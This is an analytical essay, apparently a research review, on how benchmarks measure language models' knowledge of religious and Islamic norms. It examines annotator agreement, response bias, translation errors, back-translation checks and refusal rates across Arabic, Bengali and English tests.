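The Iranian dataset's published kappa of 0.56 means that two annotators chose the same label for the same norm about 72% of the time. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. Chance agreement here is about 36% (0.449² + 0.311² + 0.240²), which is how often two annotators would agree if they picked labels at random, in proportion to how common each label is.

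The paper gives agreement by label as 76% for Taboo, 58% for Expected and 38% for Normal. These look like kappas too, since combining them with the standard weights gives 0.564, almost exactly the overall figure. If so, the 38% for Normal is agreement beyond chance rather than raw agreement. When one annotator chose Normal, a second would have chosen it about 57% of the time (0.311 + 0.38 × 0.689). The same calculation gives 77% for Expected and 82% for Taboo. More than half of the disagreement was between Expected and Normal.

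These rates are also roughly the F1 scores one annotator would get if scored against another's labels. When the norms were in English and Iran was named, GPT-4o scored 0.79 on Expected and 0.81 on Taboo, about the same as a person. On Normal it scored 0.19, far below a person's 0.57. The comparison slightly favors the model, because a majority label is easier to match than one person's choice.

Disagreement between people therefore makes Normal a difficult label, but it can't by itself push a model's score close to zero. A model could score that low if it consistently read "widely accepted" as "allowed", because it would then answer "Expected" for nearly every permitted act, whatever the language of the norm. This is especially plausible in the Iranian study because the definitions stayed in English throughout. BRAND's definitions are in the same language as the norm, but they make the same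 fine distinction in both languages.

The persistent failures on Normal are the best evidence in BRAND for missing knowledge, but they may thus come from the label itself. BRAND has no published agreement figures to test this directly. The Iranian figures are only a rough substitute because they come from three Muslim university students of one nationality, who judged social customs more than religious law.

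### Separating response bias from knowledge

Response bias can also make a model look more knowledgeable in one language than in the other. BRAND's published tables are enough to estimate the size of this effect, though Gemini has to be left out because its English figures are copies of Mistral's.

Qwen's overall accuracy on the label prompt is the average of its accuracies on the three labels, weighted by the 976 Expected, 422 Normal and 242 Taboo norms:

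Bengali: (976 × 59.6 + 422 × 35.1 + 242 × 78.5) ÷ 1,640 = 56.1%

English: (976 × 89.5 + 422 × 9.0 + 242 × 79.7) ÷ 1,640 = 67.3%

In English, Qwen labelled about 292 more Expected norms correctly, 110 fewer Normal ones and 3 more Taboo ones. Its score was higher mainly because it answered "Expected" more often, and most of the correct answers on the test are "Expected".

A plain average over the three labels removes this advantage, because a program that gave any one answer every time would score 33.3%. For Qwen, the plain average is (59.6 + 35.1 + 78.5) ÷ 3 = 57.7% in Bengali and (89.5 + 9.0 + 79.7) ÷ 3 = 59.4% in English. The table gives both measures for the four models, with Bengali first.

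| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Mean over the three labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 64.2 / 67.7 | 57.9 / 61.6 |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 50.8 / 65.4 | 56.6 / 61.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7 / 60.9 | 50.8 / 51.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.1 / 67.3 | 57.7 / 59.4 |
| Always "Expected" | 59.5 | 33.3 |

The advantage of English almost disappears for Qwen and Gemma and shrinks from about 15 points to 5 for Mistral. Llama's advantage stays at about 3.5 points, so a shift towards "Expected" doesn't explain it. All four models score far above 33.3%, mostly because they recognise taboos.

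Qwen answered "Expected" more often in English than in Bengali, but in both languages the answer did little to distinguish Expected norms from Normal ones. Hossain and colleagues report that "Expected" made up between 82.6% and 94.3% of the wrong answers on Normal norms in Bengali, and more than 90% in English. Qwen therefore answered "Expected" in Bengali for 60% of the Expected norms and between 54% and 61% of the Normal ones. In English, it did so for 90% of the Expected norms and at least 82% of the Normal ones. Qwen may not know what each religion encourages, or the wording of the norms may not make clear which label BRAND's makers chose.

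Newer models' errors also depend on how the question is asked. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 3,323 norms in English. Some norms apply to everyone, such as the ban on torture, and others belong to one culture, such as not standing chopsticks upright in rice. When asked to classify each norm as universal or specific, GPT-4.1 called 70% of the universal norms specific. The researchers then asked, for one country at a time, whether a norm was specifically tied to that country's culture. No model tied more than 1.9% of the universal norms to any country.

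GPT-4.1 can't have learned between one question and the next that torture is wrong everywhere. The opposite error became more common in the second format, with some models linking a third of the specific norms to a wrong country. That result is less clear because neighbouring countries often share customs, so some of those answers may have been right.

### Five categories of Islamic law and several schools

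Muslim jurists traditionally grade acts as obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked or forbidden. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of Islamic scholarship, includes a question asking models to list these five categories. A model that knows them still has to convert them into BRAND's three labels. Obligatory and recommended acts fit Expected, and forbidden acts fit Taboo. A permitted act should be Normal, but BRAND defines Normal as "tolerated or permissible, though not necessarily preferred", which describes a disliked act at least as well. A disliked act could also be Taboo if believers strongly discourage it.

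Having fewer labels sometimes keeps scholarly disputes from affecting the score. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) checks AI-written texts about Islam against published sources. One text called the annual animal sacrifice recommended but not obligatory. Most scholars agree, but the Hanafi school considers it obligatory. BRAND would label both positions Expected, so a model could not be marked wrong for following either one.

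Other disputes affect which label is correct. Another text in the same evaluation stated that Islam doesn't explicitly forbid celebrating birthdays, while the website IslamQA rules that a Muslim may not even accept an invitation to a birthday party. The first position suggests Normal and the second Taboo. Similarly, *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) records that Abu Hanifa and Malik, the founders of two Sunni schools, held that Islam does not prescribe a funeral prayer for an absent person. Other jurists accept the practice.

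*SAHM* reports significant disagreement between schools in 14.4% of its Islamic finance samples. The share was 8% for *riba* and 22% for *zakat* (obligatory almsgiving), the two largest categories. *SAHM* accepts any legitimate ruling in disputed cases, whereas BRAND accepts one label. Finance may not be typical of religious law, but a similar rate of disagreement in BRAND would explain only a small part of the failure on Normal, where the four models missed between 85% and 99% of the norms in English.

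The problem extends beyond Islam. The prompt for Hinduism, for example, doesn't specify which Hindu tradition's rule on alcohol to apply.

People from similar backgrounds can also disagree for good reasons. Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, had native Arabic speakers rate how culturally appropriate models' answers were, from 1 to 5, and explain each rating, with three raters per answer. The 50 answers with the widest disagreement had each received both a 1 and a 5. In almost all of them, the raters at both extremes gave coherent reasons. They often differed on whether a good answer should take an explicitly Arab-Islamic position or present several views evenly. Altinisik and colleagues argue that choosing a single correct label would settle such differences "by fiat". These 50 answers were the most extreme of 9,738, though, and on average 74% of ratings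 for the same answer were within one point of each other.

### Errors that vague labels do not explain

Annotators in the Iranian study agreed much more about taboos, so the blurred line between Expected and Normal does little to explain why a model would miss one. On BRAND, Qwen mislabelled about 52 of the 242 Taboo norms in Bengali and 49 in English. Gemma missed about 75 in English. If people agree as well about religious taboos as the Iranian annotators did about social ones, many of these errors need another explanation.

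Some errors also put a norm at the opposite end of the scale. In Bengali, Llama mislabelled about 160 Expected norms, 78% of them as Taboo. Someone who was merely unsure whether a religion encourages or permits an act would not answer that the religion discourages it. In the Iranian study, annotators labelled it Taboo for a woman to travel abroad without her spouse's permission, but GPT-4o labelled it Expected. GPT-4o also treated reading the Qur'an and reciting Ramadan prayers as expected of non-Muslims in Iran.

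Errors like these are more likely to reflect missing knowledge than any failure on Normal. But some may have occurred because Llama labeled an act instead of its avoidance, as can happen with the loan norm. In those cases, its "Taboo" answer would have come from knowledge of the rule.

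## How much error does translating the test introduce?

When a model calls an encouraged practice taboo, the cause may be missing knowledge of the religion or a translation that changed the norm. Estimates of the error that translation adds range from almost none to a 14.5% fall in accuracy, partly because researchers have measured different things. It is still unclear whether translation introduces systematic errors in tests of Islamic law. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which covers seven schools of law and 1,200 years, leaves that question to future work.

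### How a translation can change a norm

Some religious terms have no ready English equivalent, and a translator may substitute something else. Shormani (2024), in *Can ChatGPT capture swearing nuances?*, had ChatGPT translate 30 Islamic oaths, many of them Yemeni, and compared the results with a published human translation. These are some of the worst mismatches:

| Oath | ChatGPT | Human translators |
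|---|---|---|
| *fawq al-khatmah* | Above the rosary! | By the Qur'an! |
| *bi-hajr Allah* | By the stone of God! | For God's sake! |
| *aliya al-talaq* | Aliya divorces me | By the Sacredness of Marriage! |
| *ihlaf yamin* | I swear by my right hand! | Swear me! |

*Khatmah* means the Qur'an here, so translating it as "prayer beads" would turn a norm about swearing on the Qur'an into one about prayer beads. In the third oath, a man stakes his marriage on his word, but ChatGPT mistook *aliya* ("on me") for a woman's name. In the fourth, the speaker tells someone else to swear, but in the translation the speaker swears.

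ChatGPT's wording matches the human version for only six of the 30 oaths, ignoring small words like "the". This count makes ChatGPT look worse than it was, because Shormani co-wrote the human translation used as the standard and some of the differences are a matter of taste. "May death befall me!" is about as good as the human "I hope to die!", and "By the Sacredness of Marriage!" leaves out the divorce altogether. The oaths were also short phrases without the context a full norm would usually provide, and today's models are much stronger than the ChatGPT of 2024.

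A translation can also change the strength of a duty. *Sacred or Synthetic?* notes that *wajib* has a specific meaning in the Hanafi school, while other schools treat it as equivalent to *fard*, another term for an obligatory act. Translating both as "obligatory" loses the Hanafi distinction, though this doesn't matter on a test that labels both Expected. Translating *makruh* ("disliked") as "not allowed" would matter more, because it could move the norm from Normal to Taboo.

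Translation can also change the meaning of the answer options. Thellmann and colleagues found a question about morals in which the option "Wrong" had been translated into French as "Faux", which means "false", so a moral judgement had become a factual one.

Other changes make an item easier. An English translation of Persian stories explained *tombak* as "a type of Persian drum", which helped models answer questions meant to test whether they recognised Persian culture. Glossing *riba* as "forbidden interest" would also give away the answer to the loan norm. Grammar can reveal an answer too. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes items whose question and answer options were translated separately, after which grammatical gender pointed to the correct option.

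Finally, a translation can keep the facts but change the tone. In one Reddit post, the neutral English "sleeping with her" became a coarser verb in Polish. A model might judge the act more harshly for that reason alone.

### Moral themes in 50,000 translated posts

The Polish example comes from the largest study of whether moral content survives translation. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter. Trained annotators had already marked which of five moral themes each post raised: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Sanctity covers purity and religion, as in a post calling marriage sacred.

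The first measure was similarity of meaning. A program called LaBSE converts a sentence in any of many languages into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The English posts and their Polish translations averaged 0.889, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs.

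The second measure compared how well classifiers, programs trained to detect the moral themes, worked on the Polish and English posts. Skórski scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen post with the theme than to a randomly chosen post without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives the English score first and the Polish score second.

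| Theme | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 0.766 / 0.765 | 0.813 / 0.802 |
| Care | 0.850 / 0.843 | 0.845 / 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 / 0.771 | 0.843 / 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.806 / 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 / 0.785 | 0.837 / 0.818 |

For sanctity, the theme closest to religious norms, the loss was 0.001 on Reddit (indistinguishable from zero) and 0.011 on Twitter. The loss was largest for authority. Skórski attributes this to cultural differences in how Poles express authority, but no Polish speakers labelled the translated posts, so the explanation is untested.

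These small losses are weaker evidence about norm tests than they seem. The labels record which theme a post raises, not which side it takes. A translation that dropped the "not" from "this is not sacred" would still be about sanctity, but the same error in a norm would reverse the correct answer. The classifiers were also trained on Polish posts, so they could adapt to a word that Claude consistently mistranslated, while a language model taking a translated norm test has no such training.

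A Claude Sonnet model also judged a sample of about 200 translations from each of ten collections of posts. It found no problems in 94.6% and serious errors, such as reversed meanings, in 1.5%. At that rate, a test the size of BRAND would have about 36 seriously mistranslated norms. The true rate could be higher, because a model that misunderstands an idiom when translating may well misunderstand it again when judging.

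### Persian stories in English

*PERCUL* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger loss. It contains 592 multiple-choice questions about short Persian stories that hint at a custom or object without naming it. In one story, a daughter comes home with the best exam result in her class. Her mother fetches a small container that fills the room with fragrant smoke, and circles her daughter while silently reciting a prayer. The correct answer is that the mother burned *espand* (wild rue seeds), and one wrong answer is that she lit an incense stick.

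When GPT-4o translated the stories into English, the best models from the leading families became 6.6% to 14.5% less accurate. To find out why, the researchers examined the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered correctly in Persian and missed in English:

- About 27% contained a translation error. For example, Persian has separate words for the bowls that hold powdered sugar, sugar cubes and crystal sugar, and GPT-4o called all of them a "sugar bowl".
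- Nearly 19% were correct translations that had lost a cultural nuance, such as the special respect that Persians show to bread.
- The remaining 54% were accurate translations that Sonnet still got wrong.

The 27% is therefore a share of the questions that Sonnet newly missed, not of all the translated stories. If Sonnet had newly missed 15% of the questions, translation errors would account for misses on about 4% of the whole test and lost nuances for about 3%.

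Language seems to explain the largest group, since Sonnet answered those questions correctly in Persian but failed on accurate English versions. But GPT-4o and Sonnet drafted the Persian stories, which people then edited. Sonnet may have done better in Persian partly because it had written some of the stories.

Sonnet answered a smaller set of questions correctly only in English. Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues attribute these gains to added explanations like the one for *tombak*. Because such gains offset some of the losses, the fall in accuracy understates how many questions translation affected.

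The Polish and Persian results can both be right. If translation loses one telling word, a classifier that detects a broad moral theme can rely on the others, while a question about a Persian custom may depend on a single object. Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues also chose topics for being specific to Persian culture, whereas the posts in the Polish study were mostly about politics and everyday disputes. Over half of the questions that Sonnet newly missed had accurate translations, so even a perfect translator might not have prevented those errors.

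The kind of text probably also matters. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely AI translations matched the wording of human ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, openly available models averaged 39.5 for legal texts and 12.4 for literature. Differences between the language pairs may explain some of that gap.

For religious norms, the risk of translation error should therefore vary by item. "Help the poor" is more likely to be translated accurately than a norm that depends on the meaning of *riba* or *khatmah*.

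### What happens when researchers correct the translations

Thellmann and colleagues estimated how much translation errors usually lower models' scores on more ordinary tests. They used English questions on science, mathematics and other academic subjects that the program DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. AI models marked the translation errors, and the researchers compared how often eight other models correctly answered translated questions with and without errors. They also accounted for whether each model had answered the English original correctly.

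Translation errors were associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point lower chance of a correct answer. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in 63% of the translated cases, and its estimate of the loss per error was 6.76 points, which implies an average loss of about 4.3 points across the test (0.63 × 6.76). These are correlations, and questions that are hard to translate may also be harder to answer for other reasons.

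On BRAND, Llama scored about 3.5 points higher in English than in Bengali, and Mistral about 15 points higher. If the Bengali norms were the translations, a 4.3-point loss from translation could explain all of Llama's gap but less than a third of Mistral's. The loss is probably smaller on BRAND, though, because two bilingual experts checked every norm. Translation errors are unlikely to explain why one model beats another, since Thellmann and colleagues estimated that removing them would leave the ranking almost unchanged.

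A more direct approach is to correct the translations and test the models again, as *Mind the Gap... or Not?* did for 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. In one problem, the English question was how many girls were not in the girl scouts, but the German version left out the "not". The same error in a norm would usually reverse its correct label.

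The researchers retranslated a question whenever most of the strong models failed it. They also fixed the program that extracts the final number from a model's reply, which had misread French number formats and Bengali numerals. The table shows how many points higher each model scored in English than in the other language, before and after these changes.

| Model and language | Original | Answer reading fixed | Questions fixed | Both fixed |
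|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, German | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 17.6 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 12.0 | 56.0 | 8.8 |

Gemini's gap in German came entirely from errors in the questions. Gemma's large gap in Bengali looked like a weakness in the model's Bengali but came mostly from errors in the scoring program. Both kinds of error contributed to GPT-5's gap in French. After these corrections, gaps between languages of 7.6 and 8.8 points remained for the two weaker models.

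The method was likely to narrow the gap, because the researchers kept revising a question until models could solve it. It also missed errors that models could correct for. One translation said "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", but most models inferred the intended day, and the researchers found the mistake only by reading the question themselves.

Revising questions in this way is reasonable in mathematics, where the correct answer is rarely in doubt, but it would be risky for religious norms. If researchers rewrote every norm that strong models missed until the models gave the reference label, they would remove evidence of missing knowledge along with the translation errors.

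Retranslation can also raise scores by making the text easier. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared human translations of existing tests with AI translations of the same questions. Models scored higher on the AI version in all 23 combinations of test and language. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.1%. Accuracy in English was 91.2%, so the apparent language gap shrank from 10 points to about 4 with the same models.

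This is probably because AI translations stay close to the English wording. More generally, Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, describes translated text as simpler and more explicit than text people write in their own language. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the new translations of the mathematics problems, so some of the improvement on those problems may have the same cause. An AI-translated norm test could likewise hide a real language effect.

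### What each translation check misses

Researchers who cannot read the target language often rely on back-translation, in which a person or program translates the text back into the original language to compare it with the source. The second translation can hide a mistake in the first. If an Arabic test uses the word *riba* and the English version says "avoid usury", a program may well translate "usury" back into Arabic as *riba*. The result would match the source, and the researchers would miss the change of meaning in the English.

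*AskQE* (2025) measured how often back-translation hides errors by inserting errors into translations and having GPT-4 look for them after back-translation. About 87% of omissions and 90% of altered meanings were still visible. *IndicDBBench* (2026), a test in Indian languages, found that back-translation scores were no better than chance at flagging its most obvious translation failures, partly because English left untranslated comes back unchanged.

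Back-translation can also give false reassurance. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of farm machinery manuals, describes an earlier experiment with 52 users of machine translation. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident, but their translations did not improve.

Back-translation can miss major errors in religious texts. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested AI translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. It back-translated 3,000 passages and ranked them by how much of the original wording was lost. Reviewing the worst 600 would have caught 139 major errors, about two thirds of the total. The sample contained unusually many risky passages, which probably made the errors easier to find.

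Comparing several translations of the same text helps only a little more than back-translation. In the Pali study, a score based partly on how far a translation differed from others caught 147 of about 207 major errors, but back-translation had also caught 128 of those. The two methods together missed 49. Translators can also agree on a questionable choice, as most of those in Benazeer's count of English Qur'ans did with "usury".

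Embedding similarity is good at detecting a translation of the wrong sentence but poor at detecting a reversed meaning. *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically* (2026) tested whether LaBSE, the program from the Polish study, could tell correct translation pairs from pairs whose source sentence had been negated. Its AUROC was 0.68 for Spanish and 0.65 for Hindi, where 0.5 is chance. When the translation came from a different sentence, the AUROC was 1.00 in both languages.

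A stricter form of back-translation used a program to check whether the returned sentence had the same logical meaning as the original. It did much better, scoring 0.93 and 0.96 on the negated pairs, though the exact figures are uncertain because the comparison used only 39 correct translations. Even so, the average similarity of 0.889 in the Polish study is weak evidence that Claude kept every "not".

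Bilingual reviewers can catch errors of this kind, but their ratings don't reliably indicate how much needs fixing. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in several languages, experts gave machine translations an average of over 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness. They changed 9.1% of the words in the Thai translations despite rating them relatively highly, and made fewer changes to the Swahili translations, which they rated lower.

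Reviewers can also correct the wrong text. During work on *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, some reviewers changed the source to match the machine translation. A reviewer who reads both versions knows what the translation is supposed to mean, and may not notice that it would mislead someone who sees it alone. A better check for such errors would be to have a second bilingual person classify the translated norm without seeing the source.

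### Adapting the item instead of translating it

Some researchers argue that even an accurate translation can be unsuitable, because it carries one culture's setting into another. An accurate Korean translation of a dilemma set at Thanksgiving may still describe a situation that few Koreans would ever face. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, therefore adapted their moral dilemmas to each culture. Their test, MCLASH, has 1,852 situations in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish.

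They started with 345 English situations, each with descriptions of characters who hold different values. In one situation, a fire chief in Oregon is reprimanded for thinking that he and his staff could take wood from felled trees. The model has to answer yes, no or ambiguous to whether punishing him is acceptable to a character who values both ethical public service and forgiveness.

Qwen3-32B rewrote the situations for each of the other five languages, with instructions to replace names, institutions and events but preserve the values in conflict. Amazon, for example, could become the Korean company Naver. Native speakers then revised the results using a checklist, and the researchers back-translated them to check for remaining American details. They dropped situations that did not suit a culture, leaving between 264 (Chinese) and 330 (Malay) per language.

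Adaptation makes the situations more natural but the languages harder to compare. With a prompting method described below, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 71.0 in English and 47.1 in Hindi on macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three answers. The gap could come from the model's weaker Hindi, but it could also come from differences in the test, since the Hindi set has its own selection of 277 situations and many details have changed. Comparing only the situations that exist in both languages would remove the difference in selection but not the changes in detail.

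There is also no simple measure of whether an adaptation is correct. Because several replacements can be equally suitable, Lee and colleagues do not report annotator agreement for the revisions. They also treat each language as a single culture, which would be a serious problem in a test of religious norms, since Hindi speakers include both Hindus and Muslims.

MCLASH can change so many details because the correct answer depends on the character's stated values, which the adaptation is meant to preserve. A religious norm usually has no such stated values to fix the answer, so replacing a mosque with a temple, or a loan with a savings account, may change which rule applies and therefore the reference label. Experts would have to label the adapted norm again, and it would no longer be a parallel item.

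Lee and colleagues also tried to improve the answers without changing the situations. Their prompting method, MET, gives the model a list of 37 moral theories, values and ways of reasoning. The model selects those that fit the situation and uses them to reason in the user's language. A version called MET-D also trains the model on its own reasoning about invented dilemmas, using only the cases where it reached the correct answer. The table gives the average macro-F1 on MCLASH across the six languages.

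| Model | Ordinary prompt | MET | MET-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 57.1 | 64.8 |

The prompt alone made little difference to the Qwen models' scores and lowered Gemma's, but the added training raised all three by 3 to 4 points. The situations stayed the same, so some of the original errors came from how the models handled the task rather than from the test's wording.

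## Do models lack religious knowledge even in the language they handle best?

A model can appear to lack religious knowledge because it processes the language of the test poorly. Testing it in its strongest language, usually English, removes that explanation. If GPT-4o misstates a ruling on fasting when tested in English, poor comprehension of Arabic or Bengali is not the cause.

An English test question may be a translation, as it often is when the source is a work of Islamic law. A model may also know a particular fact better in a language other than its strongest. Jurists wrote most of classical Islamic law in Arabic, so a model might have learned a ruling in Arabic and be unable to produce it in English. A test written in Arabic from Arabic sources avoids translation errors, but most models are weaker in Arabic. The evidence for missing knowledge is therefore strongest when models fail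 in both languages.

### The same rulings in Arabic and English

*Sacred or Synthetic?*, from August 2025, introduced FiqhQA, a test of Islamic jurisprudence (*fiqh*) in Arabic and English. Its researchers extracted rulings by hand from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the positions of the four main Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali). The rulings cover prayer, fasting, ritual purity, marriage and divorce, almsgiving and pilgrimage. GPT-4o turned them into 120 Arabic questions, each with one reference answer per school, and translated everything into English. People checked both versions.

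Six models then answered every question in their own words, according to a named school, giving 480 answers per model in each language. GPT-4o compared these with the reference answers and rated each one fully correct, partly correct or wrong. The table gives the percentages, with English first.

| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 / 28 | 38 / 53 | 17 / 19 |
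| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 / 26 | 44 / 51 | 16 / 23 |
| Fanar 9B | 37 / 28 | 38 / 48 | 26 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 / 6 | 39 / 36 | 38 / 58 |
| Allam 7B | 24 / 9 | 36 / 45 | 40 / 46 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 15 / 7 | 46 / 47 | 39 / 47 |

Even in English, every model gave fully correct answers to fewer than half of the questions. This overstates how much the models didn't know, because a complete answer could be marked only partly correct if it included extra relevant detail. Wrong answers are firmer evidence of missing knowledge, and they made up about one in six answers from the two best models and about 40% from the three weakest.

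Some of these errors may still reflect mistakes in the test. The researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries on it, so mistakes in the other schools' reference answers were more likely to go uncorrected. In English, GPT-4o did best on Hanafi rulings (56% fully correct) and worst on Maliki ones (37%). The researchers suspect that the web has more Hanafi material, but more accurate reference answers could also have contributed. Fanar, however, scored 35% on both schools.

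All six models gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic. For GPT-4o the share fell by 18 points, but wrong answers rose by only 2, so the drop was mostly a shift from complete to partial answers. Fanar, built for Arabic and English, gave slightly fewer wrong answers in Arabic. Only Gemma 2 gave many more, with a rise of 20 points. These net changes hide differences between schools. GPT-4o's wrong answers, for example, rose from 10% to 22% on Hanafi rulings but fell from 18% to 12% on Shafi'i ones.

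Poor translation into Arabic can't explain the drop, because the questions were originally in Arabic. Translation into English could still have widened the gap by making the questions simpler and more explicit.

The scoring may also have widened the gap between Arabic and English. Two people per language rated a tenth of the answers. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was lower in Arabic (0.69) than in English (0.82). GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.68 in Arabic and 0.77 in English. Low agreement doesn't show which way the ratings erred, but random errors on a three-point scale tend to push answers from both ends towards the middle, which could explain some of the growth in partly correct Arabic answers.

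Arabic legal terms are another possible cause. A judge may mark down an answer that uses *wajib* where the reference answer has *fard*, a difference that disappears in English when both are translated as "obligatory". The judge's instructions did not cover how the schools use such terms.

GPT-4o also wrote the questions, translated them, judged the answers and took the test. *IslamicMMLU* criticises FiqhQA for this, warning of circular evaluation. The rulings came from an encyclopedia and people reviewed the text, so the test does not simply measure agreement with GPT-4o. But GPT-4o may have scored higher because the questions used its own phrasing and it marked its own answers. The other five models also did worse in Arabic, which this advantage would not explain. If GPT-4o judged Arabic answers more strictly, that would explain it, but the study did not test for this separately.

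FiqhQA is therefore good evidence that models of 2024 and 2025 made real errors about Islamic law in English. It is weaker evidence that they knew much less in Arabic, since much of the drop in Arabic could come from less complete answers or the scoring.

### Do refusals show what a model doesn't know?

A model that says "I don't know" more often in Arabic might seem to know less in that language. The same researchers tested this on a tenth of the questions, with 48 answers per model in each language. The prompt told the model to admit ignorance if it had the slightest doubt, and warned that otherwise "you will go to jail". A stricter version added that any mistake would get the user imprisoned and fined.

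With the basic warning, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined about 90% of the questions on Islamic law in Arabic and 20% in English. Only about 9% of its Arabic replies were correct answers. On the full Arabic test, without the warning, 26% of its answers were fully correct and another 51% were partly correct. Unless the smaller sample used with the warning was unusually hard, Gemini declined some questions it could have answered, so not every refusal meant missing knowledge.

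Gemini's share of wrong answers was 7 percentage points higher in Arabic than in English, but its refusal rate was 70 points higher, which also suggests greater caution in Arabic.

Fanar's refusals are even harder to attribute to ignorance. Under a stricter warning, its refusals in English fell from 25% to 4%, or from about 12 answers to 2. The warning could not have taught Fanar the rulings for the ten or so questions it stopped refusing. Under the same strict warning in Arabic, it declined 84% of the questions.

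These figures are rough. For example, the study reports that 1% of Gemini's Arabic replies were wrong, although a single wrong reply out of 48 would be about 2%. But the difference between 90% and 20% is far too large to come from rounding.

Refusals would be better evidence of a knowledge gap if models mostly declined questions they would otherwise get wrong, but most models seem poor at identifying those questions. *IslamicTurathBench* had ten systems answer open-ended questions from memory and state their confidence from 0 to 100%. It then measured how closely the ranking of answers by confidence matched their ranking by quality, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match. GPT-5.1 scored 0.50, Gemini 3 Pro 0.14 and the other eight between 0.06 and 0.27.

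Without a strong warning, models rarely decline to answer. In *IslamicLegalBench*, none of the nine models declined more than 4% of the questions, even though the best model answered only about two thirds correctly. A refusal rate therefore reflects the prompt and the model's caution more than its knowledge.

### Recognising a ruling and producing it

Newer tests in Arabic show that models' results depend heavily on the form of the question. *IslamicMMLU* uses multiple-choice questions drawn from Arabic texts, with 2,013 on the Qur'an, 4,000 on hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and 4,000 on Islamic law. Of the law questions, 800 measure which school of law a model prefers and don't count towards its score.

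Average accuracy across 26 models ranged from 39.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Random guessing would score 25%. On the law questions alone, the same two models scored 45.2% and 89.1%. Gemini 3 Flash had both the Arabic and most of the knowledge that these questions require.

The remaining errors were concentrated in a few tasks. The best score on questions about where the schools of law agree and differ was 76.7%. Gemini 3 Flash got 82.9% when judging whether a hadith was authentic, good, weak or fabricated, compared with about 96% on the other hadith tasks. The paper's text describes matching a hadith to its chapter as the hardest task, but its results table doesn't support that.

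More training in Arabic did not guarantee more knowledge. Jais-2-70B and ALLaM-7B, two models specialised in Arabic, averaged 63.4% and 59.5%, well below GPT-4o at 77.3%. Fanar-Sadiq, which looks up Islamic sources before answering, scored 81.6%, while the ordinary Fanar model scored 66.0%. This suggests that missing knowledge limited Fanar more than weak Arabic did, though the two systems may differ in other ways.

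Choosing the right ruling from four options is easier than stating it without them. *SAHM* measured the difference with 2,000 questions based on fatwas (religious rulings) about finance, collected from 13 official websites in seven Arab countries. Each question has a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the open-ended answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (0–10) |
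|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 | 90.8 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.9 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.7 | 6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.9 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.9 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 1.4 |

Two lower-scoring models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, chose the right option equally often, but Haiku did much better when it had to write the ruling itself. This is better evidence of a gap between recognition and generation than Claude Opus 4.5's two scores, which the paper also treats as evidence of one. Opus chose the right option on 91.8% of questions and scored 8.8 out of 10 when writing rulings. These are different measures, and they hardly suggest a drop.

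Part of that difference may come from style, since the judge also gave points for clear Arabic. Gemini's lead is also less certain than it looks, because one Gemini model drafted the questions and another judged the answers. However, the judge's scores closely matched those of two Arabic-speaking experts on a sample of 200 answers, with a correlation of 0.92.

The researchers also sorted 500 wrong answers from across the benchmark, including some on accounting and business, by type of error. Misunderstood concepts and wrong rulings made up 58.5%, and fabricated evidence another 11.4%. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, labeled a permitted transaction forbidden and cited an invented version of a hadith as support. Calculation errors made up only 0.3%.

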